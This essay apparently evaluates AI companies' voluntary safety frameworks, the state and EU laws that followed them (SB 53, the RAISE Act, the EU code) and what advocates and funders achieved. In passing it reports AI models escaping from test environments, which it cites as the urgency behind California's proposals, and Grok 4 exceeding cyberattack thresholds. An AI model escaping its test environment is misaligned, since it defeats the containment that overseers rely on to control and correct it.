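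The 14% figure combines all the companies and the whole period, so it can't show whether frameworks made companies more responsive. Showing that would require comparing the same company before and after it adopted a framework, or comparing similar companies with and without one.

### What else could explain the changes

Nobody has made a comparison like that for AI safeguards, and it would be difficult. King and Lenox could compare thousands of chemical plants inside and outside Responsible Care. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and nearly all of them have a framework.

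Companies without a safety framework are a poor guide to what the others would have done without one. Unlike Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek released open models during this period, so they couldn't force users to keep a classifier in place. Meta also released open models even though it had a framework, so the decision to release open models explains more of the difference than the framework does.

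xAI is a closer comparison. Two months after Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections, xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report and only a draft framework, whose thresholds the model exceeded in cyberattack tests. This fits the idea that a framework in force makes a company more careful. It fits just as well with the idea that careful companies write serious frameworks and would have been careful without them. Anthropic wrote the first framework before anyone required it to, so it was hardly a typical company to begin with.

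Companies also have other reasons to do what their frameworks call for, and those reasons have grown stronger. When Anthropic activated level 3 in May 2025, California hadn't yet passed its AI safety law and the European Union hadn't finished its code of practice for AI developers, so those rules can't have required the change. That is another reason to treat it as the strongest case of a framework changing what a company did. By the time of Astra, both were in place, and OpenAI (2026) had written its Frontier Governance Framework with them in mind. OpenAI also had to consider lawsuits and customers who wouldn't want to buy from a company whose models attack other businesses.

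Several companies also had models that raised the same concerns. In June 2025, a month after Anthropic's change, OpenAI described the steps it was taking as its own models approached the "high" threshold for biology. Anthropic says that some competitors have since introduced classifiers like its own, and sees this as evidence that its policy influenced them. It may be partly right, but companies whose models could help with the same weapons might also have developed similar defences independently. Anthropic's policy may therefore have made these protections earlier and stronger, rather than caused companies to introduce protections they would never have adopted otherwise.

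Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, which offers a rough test of how the old policy worked. Karnofsky expected to lose little from the change because he thought most of the pressure on staff had come from a public goal that leaders supported. Anthropic finished its automated search for jailbreaks early, which fits his view, but the company had chosen that goal partly because it was achievable. The threat of a pause would have mattered most for safeguards that are much harder to build, such as protection against state-backed hackers, but according to Karnofsky the old policy wasn't producing much progress on those.

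## Did voluntary frameworks lead to binding rules?

Voluntary frameworks have led in part to binding rules. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union has a code of practice with a similar requirement. Much of what these rules require comes from what companies were already doing. But the American laws leave out the promise that mattered most to many supporters, to hold back a model whose safeguards aren't ready.

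| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | Companies that sign the code and make the most capable models |
| What the framework must contain | The company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds and safeguards | How the company manages severe risks | Measurable levels of risk, and how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable |
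| Who can change it | The company, which must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days | The company, subject to the state's rules | The company, which must record its reasons and send the new text to the EU's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the EU's AI Act |
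| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are binding, and signing is the simplest way for a company to show that it meets them. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show this another way.

### From company policy to California law

In July 2025, State Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, a bill he wrote, to cover safety frameworks. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, states that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" and links to the Seoul text. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Anthropic wrote to legislators that the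 bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed.

Wiener and Anthropic both had reasons to make the bill sound modest, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill the year before. But the text supports them:

| Voluntary promise or practice | Does SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The company must describe how it does this |
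| Match safeguards to test results | The company must describe how it does this |
| Protect unreleased model weights | The company must describe how it does this |
| Publish safety results with a new model | Yes, in summary |
| Give public reasons for changing the framework | Yes, within 30 days |
| Never exceed an "intolerable" level of risk | No |
| Hold back a model until its safeguards are ready | No |

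SB 53 also has provisions that companies couldn't have supplied, such as fines, whistleblower protections and a ban on misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. Several of these ideas come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Newsom convened after his veto. One of the group's three leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had published Karnofsky's primer on if-then commitments in 2024. The idea of if-then commitments could plausibly have reached California through him, but this connection doesn't show that the primer influenced the group.

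SB 53 omits the two promises that could stop a company from going ahead. The law requires a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model, but not to reach any particular conclusion. If a company promises in its framework to wait, it must do so, but only until it removes the promise. The law is looser on this point than Anthropic's first policy, which required a change to appear in the public document before it took effect.

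SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026. The law did nothing to prevent this. Anthropic could have dropped such a commitment even from a framework the law required, as long as it published the change and the reasons for it.

### New York, and then Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act much closer to California's law. They also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size,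 leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The final RAISE Act requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. Its main advantage over SB 53 is that a new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could perhaps use that power to demand more precise frameworks. It is still small and made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By November it had opened registration for developers, and the attorney general had set up a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE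 Act*, 2026).

Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Michigan and Massachusetts have considered bills, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulation built around publishing and implementing safety frameworks. The idea's spread beyond the companies that first adopted it is probably the clearest success the frameworks have had, although the states copied one another as well as the companies.

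### Has any law gone further?

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that having something like an RSP had become a substantial part of the most promising regulation. But he didn't think any government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. In his experience, policymakers cared a lot about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, so they found it much easier to require what companies already did.

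Hubinger, whose case for RSPs had depended on regulation, was gloomier and now considered it extremely unlikely.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that the EU code already did what Karnofsky said was missing. Under the code, a company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If they aren't, the company must first reduce them to an acceptable level, which can mean withholding the model or withdrawing it from the market.

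The commenter quoted the code correctly, and Karnofsky's claim is too strong when applied to Europe. The quoted passage covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company whose competitors don't pause. Anthropic signed the code, so the code's commitment still applied after the company dropped its own commitment to pause.

However, the code lets a company that wants to release a model decide what level of risk is acceptable and judge whether the model meets that standard. For each risk, the company must define measurable levels, including at least one that its model hasn't yet reached, allow a safety margin, and justify its choices. This is more than SB 53 or the Seoul text requires.

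The EU's version is potentially stronger because the European Commission can examine a company's reasoning and, under the AI Act, order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 gives regulators no comparable power. How much the code constrains companies will therefore depend on whether the Commission is willing to tell a company that its idea of acceptable risk is wrong.

The frameworks' contribution to the EU code is also less clear. The code's levels of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do, closely resemble the companies' capability thresholds. But the AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, so the EU would have needed some procedure even if no company had written a framework. The companies probably had more influence on what form the procedure took than on whether the EU created one.

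Hubinger's pessimism seems less justified than it did in February. In November, California published recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, require independent testing and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are only proposals. According to an overview published the day before, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), no California law yet sets a standard that a model must meet before release.

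If the proposals become law, the frameworks will deserve only part of the credit. The governor's office justified the proposals by citing companies' efforts to automate AI research and dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. SB 53 may have helped by giving the state an existing law to build on, but the incidents seem to have created the urgency.

### Did the frameworks let legislators ask for less?

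Simeon Campos feared in 2023 that voluntary policies would reassure governments. California's record partly supports this concern. Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to get outside audits and be able to shut a model down. A year later, Wiener was asking companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, which most of them already had.

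The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote, calls the new bill "very light-touch". It also lists what legislators had removed from earlier drafts of SB 53 to satisfy opponents:

- independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers
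- public disclosure of risk assessments for models that only staff use, which now go to the state in confidence
- nine-tenths of the maximum fine, which had been $10 million

The timing counts against blaming the frameworks for all this. The legislature passed SB 1047 even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whatever they were used for, and that it wasn't based on enough evidence. He didn't argue that companies were already managing the risk, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

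Lobbying is a simpler explanation for the later cuts. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened SB 53 under pressure from the technology industry, which fits the committee's account. Business groups were still asking for changes in September, including 60 days for companies to correct violations.

The frameworks did make it easier to settle for less. After the stricter bill was vetoed, Wiener needed one that the governor would sign and at least one major developer would support, and he based it on what the companies were already doing. Without the frameworks, California might have passed a stronger law after the incidents of 2026, or it might have had no law when they happened. Campos's fear is reasonable, but this history doesn't show that it came true.

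Some of the frameworks' critics evidently thought the compromise was worth having. The committee lists both the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute as supporters of the bill.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum standard for the promises in it. Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months, and another promises to test them "regularly". If both go four months without a test, the first has broken the law and could be fined up to $1 million, while the second probably hasn't broken it. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague.

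The law limits this problem somewhat. A framework has to cover all ten topics, so a company can't avoid a difficult one by leaving it out. The ban on misleading statements also covers a company's other statements about catastrophic risk, although the company has a defense if it made a false statement reasonably and in good faith. The fines are also too small for a company to redraft much just to avoid them. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably bigger worries.

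It's hard to tell whether companies have responded to the incentive. Vague frameworks, such as xAI's, were common before SB 53 passed. Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026 didn't include the risk of fines. OpenAI, which is accused of breaking SB 53, defended itself partly by saying that its framework was ambiguous. That shows why ambiguity is useful to a company, but OpenAI wrote the passage in question before the law existed.

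Companies could also follow OpenAI in writing a separate document for legal compliance. They could then limit that document to what they are sure to do and keep their ambitious promises in another. SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that a court might count both documents as frameworks, but nobody has tested this.

Verification is the other weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law includes "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves the attorney general to rely on whistleblowers, journalists and suspicion. California has since passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to be audited.

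The Carnegie Endowment's report on putting SB 53 into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable. It treats the law mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policies. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state lets them design their safety practices but requires them to disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check what they disclose. On this view, setting detailed standards in 2025 would have been a mistake because the technology was changing too quickly.

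Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make, and they expect it to shape how the state manages these risks for years. That is encouraging, because requiring more detail would make it harder for companies to write vague promises, but it isn't obvious who would require it. SB 53 doesn't let any agency set rules for what a framework contains. The state's technology department can only recommend changes to which models and developers the law covers. Unless the attorney general persuades a court that a vague framework doesn't count as one, California would probably need another law.

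The authors agree with the law's critics that the state must get better at evaluating models and that SB 53 shouldn't be the last step. They disagree mostly about how much it is worth as a first step. SB 53's lack of standards will be temporary if the evidence leads to firmer rules, but it could become permanent if Congress makes a law like SB 53 the national limit.

### Attempts to override the states

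Congress has not overridden state AI laws so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to block one. A Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws, as Moses notes, but SB 53 remains in force.

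Two proposals in 2026 would have gone further. A bipartisan draft in the House would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither appears to have become law by early December.

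The Senate draft could remove the state laws that made companies follow their own promises and replace them with rules closer to what the frameworks' supporters had originally wanted.

### The companies' own standards body

The leading companies now say they want outside rules too. In summer 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. All three wanted independent testing before release and a single body to set standards, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). They disagreed about how much power to give the government. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release.

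The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that by September the three companies were planning a body without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

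The companies' plan is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA's authority comes from the government. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join, and a federal agency must approve most of its rules. So far, the plan includes neither mandatory membership nor government approval of rules, and nobody has explained how the new body would punish a member that ignored it. Without penalties, it would be more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program.

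The new body could still affect the law. SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and a standards body run by three of the leading developers would have a strong claim to define them. Precise standards could supply the detail that the law lacks, but companies could cite weak ones as evidence that they already follow the industry's best practices.

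## How much credit can funders claim, and what did the effort cost?

Advocates deserve a lot of credit for the first safety frameworks and much less for the later ones. Their funders can claim less still. The known grants to METR and its parent before 2024 total about $1.7 million, and Open Philanthropy's biggest contribution was probably Holden Karnofsky's time.

In contribution analysis, an evaluator looks for other causes before giving anyone credit. Companies could have published safety frameworks because governments asked, their own staff wanted them, or a competitor had published one. They could also have hoped to look good or avoid stricter rules.

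### What else could explain adoption

Government pressure best explains most of the twelve frameworks, because nine of them followed the Seoul announcement, mostly close to the deadline, and then the publications stopped. METR's arguments, if they had been the main cause, would not obviously have produced that pattern. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul announcement, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

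Government action explains Anthropic's framework less well. Anthropic dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit and about six weeks before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The British government supported such policies that autumn, so the coming summit may have affected the timing.

Companies might also have hoped to avoid stricter rules by restraining themselves. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that RSPs arrived when the prospects for aggressive regulation were roughly at their peak. Famous researchers had just begun to warn the public about catastrophe, and a US executive order on AI was weeks away. But several companies published their first frameworks in early 2025, when American politics had turned against regulation, so this motive can't fully explain why companies adopted them.

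Reputation probably mattered most to Anthropic, which needed to hire people who worry about AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, accused Anthropic in 2026 of using its commitments to dismiss critics and recruit such people. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic employee Drake Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment, though he thought the company's talk of not pushing the frontier forward had mattered more. So the policy was useful to Anthropic, but this doesn't show that Anthropic wrote it for that reason.

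Some employees wanted a policy like this for its own sake. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) called good RSPs "basically necessary as a first step". He wrote this after his employer had published one, so it is evidence of support inside the company but not of what prompted the policy.

Anthropic believes that its policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs. The three documents share a basic structure, and by that autumn OpenAI was already using its own name for a policy it had not yet published. Thomas, however, described the "substantive uptake" at other companies as somewhat limited.

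The advocates may have worked through several of these causes, so crediting the causes doesn't rule out crediting the advocates. METR published its proposal on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic can't have been responding to the public version. But METR had been consulting with several parties before then, and it advised Anthropic on the policy's tests. If British officials got the idea from METR or Anthropic, the Seoul deadline was a later step in the advocates' plan, but if they would have asked for some such document anyway, the advocates mainly influenced its form. Interviews with the officials who drafted the Seoul text could probably settle which is true.

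### Anthropic and the companies that came later

Comparing the companies gives a rough idea of how much the advocates' involvement mattered. This table shows averages of the scores SaferAI's researchers gave in 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The nine companies that published after Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known contact with advocates | METR advised on its tests, and Karnofsky later joined the company | METR had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI | SaferAI, a critic of RSPs, helped write G42's framework |
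| Likeliest other causes | Its own staff, recruitment | Anthropic's example, the summits | The Seoul deadline |
| Frameworks with thresholds and conditions for holding back both release and development | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 9 |
| Average score | 34% | 27% | 16% |
| Advocates' likely contribution | Large | Moderate | Small and mostly indirect |

The pattern could mean that advocates improved the documents they were closest to. It could also mean that they spent their time with the company most willing to listen, which would have written a better document anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also closer to building dangerous models than most of the other companies, and had larger safety teams.

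A cautious estimate is that the advocates brought Anthropic's framework forward by nearly 17 months, assuming Anthropic would otherwise have waited until the Seoul deadline in February 2025 to publish one. This may be too low, since governments would have found it harder to ask sixteen companies for frameworks if none had existed.

### Did the push take people away from better work?

People's time may have been the largest resource the effort used. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka wrote that no other decision had more influence on where people in AI safety worked. He estimated that work on tests and the commitments tied to them absorbed about 60% of the field's talent and funding. He would rather those resources had gone to advocating measures that would slow AI immediately, such as liability for harm or taxes on AI chips.

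One participant in the discussion, who had disagreed with Habryka about RSPs, conceded that Habryka's perspective had "aged better than mine". They also rejected significant parts of his comment, so they were not endorsing the 60% figure.

That figure is a guess, and Habryka's other numbers make it look too high. He thinks almost half of the field's safety talent works at Anthropic. He first claimed that most safety work there revolved around the RSP, but after Karnofsky objected, he said he had overstated the ratios and put the RSP's share at 15–20%. Anthropic's work on the RSP would then be at most a tenth of the field's work. To reach 60% overall, everybody outside Anthropic would have had to work on evaluations and commitments, and they didn't. Redwood Research, for instance, studied how to reduce the risk from misaligned models. The estimate could be right only if it leaves out people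 at AI companies, which Habryka may have intended.

Spending by the largest funder also points to a lower share. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security, and building up the field, and put roughly $25 million into measuring what AI agents can do. That is about 15% if both figures cover the same grants. Other grants for evaluations would raise the share, but reaching 60% would take about $76 million more.

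#### METR's reply

Beth Barnes, who leads METR, answered that METR hadn't used up much of the field's experienced technical talent. She said that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another commenter then listed fourteen people at METR, including Barnes, with long histories in the field. She acknowledged that an earlier version of her claim was overstated, but pointed out that many of the fourteen had been students or had worked on grants or policy. She also named thirty people with technical safety experience who now work at Anthropic.

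Barnes seems to be right about technical researchers, because Anthropic has attracted far more of them than METR. But Habryka replied that he was more concerned about people who can start organisations and communicate with the public, and her figures provide little information about them.

Barnes also said that METR's aim had always been wider than getting companies to make commitments. METR wants to work out how dangerous AI systems are and explain this neutrally, so that AI doesn't take the world by surprise and governments can respond well if they become willing to act. She acknowledged that she might have emphasised conditional commitments more in the past. She probably did, since Longview recommended its 2023 grant on the grounds that METR's approach combined tests with required guarantees.

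Because METR aimed for more than pledges, much of what it built is still useful after companies weaken their promises. In 2026, for example, it used its expertise to review Anthropic's risk reports and persuaded the company to revise one of them. A campaign that had asked only for pledges would have achieved less for its money.

#### Would direct advocacy have done better?

Karnofsky agreed that some of the original hopes for RSPs now look untenable, but he thought the lack of political will was an even stronger argument against calls for an immediate pause. He also said that evaluations had always attracted more resources than if-then commitments, and that most people in AI safety work on neither.

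Habryka answered that he had never expected a pause in 2023. He wanted rules that would slow AI gradually and make stronger rules easier to pass later. He said that California's vetoed SB 1047 and proposals by Senator Bernie Sanders and others to halt data centre construction showed political interest. SB 1047 is decent evidence for his view, since the legislature passed it and it would have made developers liable for some harms. But it would also have required developers to write and follow safety protocols, so supporters of frameworks can also cite it in support of their approach.

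In 2023, Habryka was less opposed to conditional promises than his later account suggests. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (Habryka and Greenblatt, 2023), he liked the idea of companies saying when they would stop, and suggested the name "Conditional Pause Commitments". But he complained that Anthropic's policy had no teeth and left the most important decisions for later. He also doubted that anyone could design safety benchmarks that would hold up under so much commercial pressure.

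Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, was more hopeful. He thought that reasonably good tests for Anthropic's levels 3 and 4 should be possible, and that cutting the risk fivefold with RSPs seemed "pretty doable". People who shared his view could reasonably put a lot of effort into RSPs for that large a reduction in risk, even though the tests later proved ambiguous. Habryka's scepticism about the policy has held up better than Greenblatt's optimism about the tests, but that doesn't show that the campaign Habryka preferred would have succeeded.

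#### What could be checked

Much of this dispute rests on people's memories and impressions, but some of it doesn't have to:

| Claim | How to check it | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and commitments took 60% of the field's talent and funding | Have two people independently sort grants and jobs by purpose, year by year | How to count projects with several purposes |
| METR drew few people from technical safety work | Look at employees' earlier jobs and ask what else they would have done | Whether they would really have done it |
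| METR's aims were always wider | Compare its grant proposals from 2022 and 2023 with later ones | Which aims drew people to join |
| Slowing AI had even less political support than conditional rules | Compare how far bills of each kind got | What a well-funded campaign for a slowdown could have achieved |
| Voluntary commitments held back stricter regulation | Interview officials and read their papers from 2023 and 2024 | What governments would have done otherwise |

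Ó hÉigeartaigh made a milder version of the last claim. He said that Anthropic had used its commitments to argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more open to harder rules. Thomas replied that the commitments were meant to make such rules more likely, by showing first that they worked at companies, and asked how they had made regulation less likely. Answering him would require evidence from government officials.

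A funder could still test part of the other strategy now. One commenter proposed paying for public awareness campaigns, using surveys to measure how many people's minds each one changes, and giving more money to those that work. The results would show what such campaigns can achieve today, but they would be only a rough guide to what campaigns could have achieved in 2023, before several alarming incidents.

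### Who has an interest in the answer?

Karnofsky is one of the best-informed sources on what RSPs did, but he is also among the least independent, because he moved from a major funder to Anthropic and is married to its president. He disclosed the marriage and his financial interests when he argued for RSPs in October 2023, but one commenter on his 2026 post was astonished that people had written such long replies without mentioning how much he stood to gain from a sale of Anthropic's shares.

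A pause could have cost Karnofsky's family a great deal, which is a good reason to discount his judgement that Anthropic was right to drop its pause commitment. It is a weaker reason to doubt his account of what he hoped for in 2023, because that account matches what he wrote then. Habryka says Anthropic employees repeatedly misled him about the RSP, but he makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments he calls clear and consistent over time.

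Advocates probably had the most influence on the companies they were closest to, but nearly all the evidence for that influence comes from people who work at those companies or have ties to them. This weakens the advocates' claim to credit.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose giving Open Philanthropy advised, was also an early investor in Anthropic. This doesn't show that his investment affected any grant, and his foundation doesn't appear to have given METR much. Future donations may be a bigger problem. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and another commenter, using a rough calculation by Claude, suggested that giving from people at the company could raise yearly spending on AI safety about tenfold. Nonprofits that hope for some of this money have a reason to criticize Anthropic less.

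Habryka had raised a related worry in 2023. He believed most people in AI safety already worked for AI companies. He thought that if he didn't object to Anthropic's policy right away, so many careers would soon depend on good relations with the companies that no one's objection would count.

The critics also have interests. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (Campos, 2023) proposed replacing the RSP approach with standard risk management, which Campos's organisation promotes. Habryka runs a forum that depends on donations, and he competes with evaluation groups for some of the same donors. These stakes are tiny compared with a share in Anthropic. But both men have spent years arguing for a different strategy, so they would naturally like to have been right.

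#### Did Open Philanthropy trust companies too much?

One critic of Open Philanthropy has argued that a bias toward trusting AI companies largely explains the focus on evaluations and RSPs. The critic said that the organisation's leaders steered many people into this work, and that the organisation sometimes tried to stop others from bluntly warning policymakers about the dangers of advanced AI. The critic thought this obstruction had eased over time, and credited Open Philanthropy with building up the field and starting the careers of several AI policy leaders.

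Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have answered this charge directly, but what promoters of RSPs wrote in 2023 is a partial defence. Paul Christiano, who founded METR's parent organisation, ARC, was helping to refine and promote RSPs. In *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he said that "voluntary action by companies isn't enough" and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He expected RSPs to make regulation easier. Karnofsky was also counting on regulation.

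The promoters of RSPs didn't trust companies to manage the danger alone, but they relied on companies to keep their most important promises until governments acted. Anthropic's unilateral pause commitment didn't last that long. The charge that Open Philanthropy discouraged blunt warnings is more serious, because those warnings might have led governments to act sooner. It is also hard for outsiders to assess, since such conversations rarely leave a public record.

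### What funders can learn

Thomas sees the failure of precise if-then commitments as "kind of a success story". Companies tried the idea voluntarily, before any government had written it into law, and found that they couldn't set sensible thresholds years in advance. A bad law might have done little for safety and provoked a backlash.

This argument has some merit, but a trial does little harm only if everyone knows it is one. Thomas says that many Anthropic employees made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that he was among those who acted poorly. Other people relied on what they heard. A funder who backs an experimental promise should therefore say publicly that it is experimental, set a date for evaluating it, and pay someone with no ties to the company to do the evaluation.

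Funders should also choose milestones that test the claim they are relying on. METR said in 2023 that widespread adoption of "high-quality RSPs" with all the key components would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. A count of published frameworks can't test that claim. Only three of the nine frameworks published after Seoul had thresholds and conditions for stopping, so a funder who counted only those would have known by the spring of 2025 that adoption was going worse than it looked.

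The argument over political will is also a reason for funders to give some money to people who think the main plan is wrong. Even a modest campaign for direct limits on AI, started in 2023 and evaluated honestly, would have given both sides better evidence than they have now. Judging by the cage-free campaigns, funders should also reserve money for the years after a pledge, when the publicity has faded and companies start to miss deadlines.

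### What funders have changed

Coefficient Giving is now spending on a much larger scale. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million, more than nine times METR's share of the Audacious Project money. The grant is for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

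The examples it gives are mostly research and public information. Redwood will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to get top mathematicians working on AI safety. Coefficient Giving has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its work on AI policy in Washington. It has paused its open call for AI governance proposals, which had offered if-then commitments as an example, partly so that staff can seek out projects themselves.

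Coefficient Giving is also trying to draw people out of AI companies, though for years experienced safety researchers have mostly moved into them. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious new safety organisations. It thinks many employees of frontier developers could achieve more by starting their own projects.

The organisation explains the expansion by saying that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that other donors may soon bring much more money to the field. Those reasons would apply even if every company had kept its promises, so the expansion doesn't prove that the organisation has changed its mind about frameworks.

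The organisation's new procedures favour speed. It approved the grant to Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This makes sense if time is short, and the organisation says it still turns down many good proposals. But fewer people now examine each plan before the money goes out, so funders will need to do more checking afterwards.
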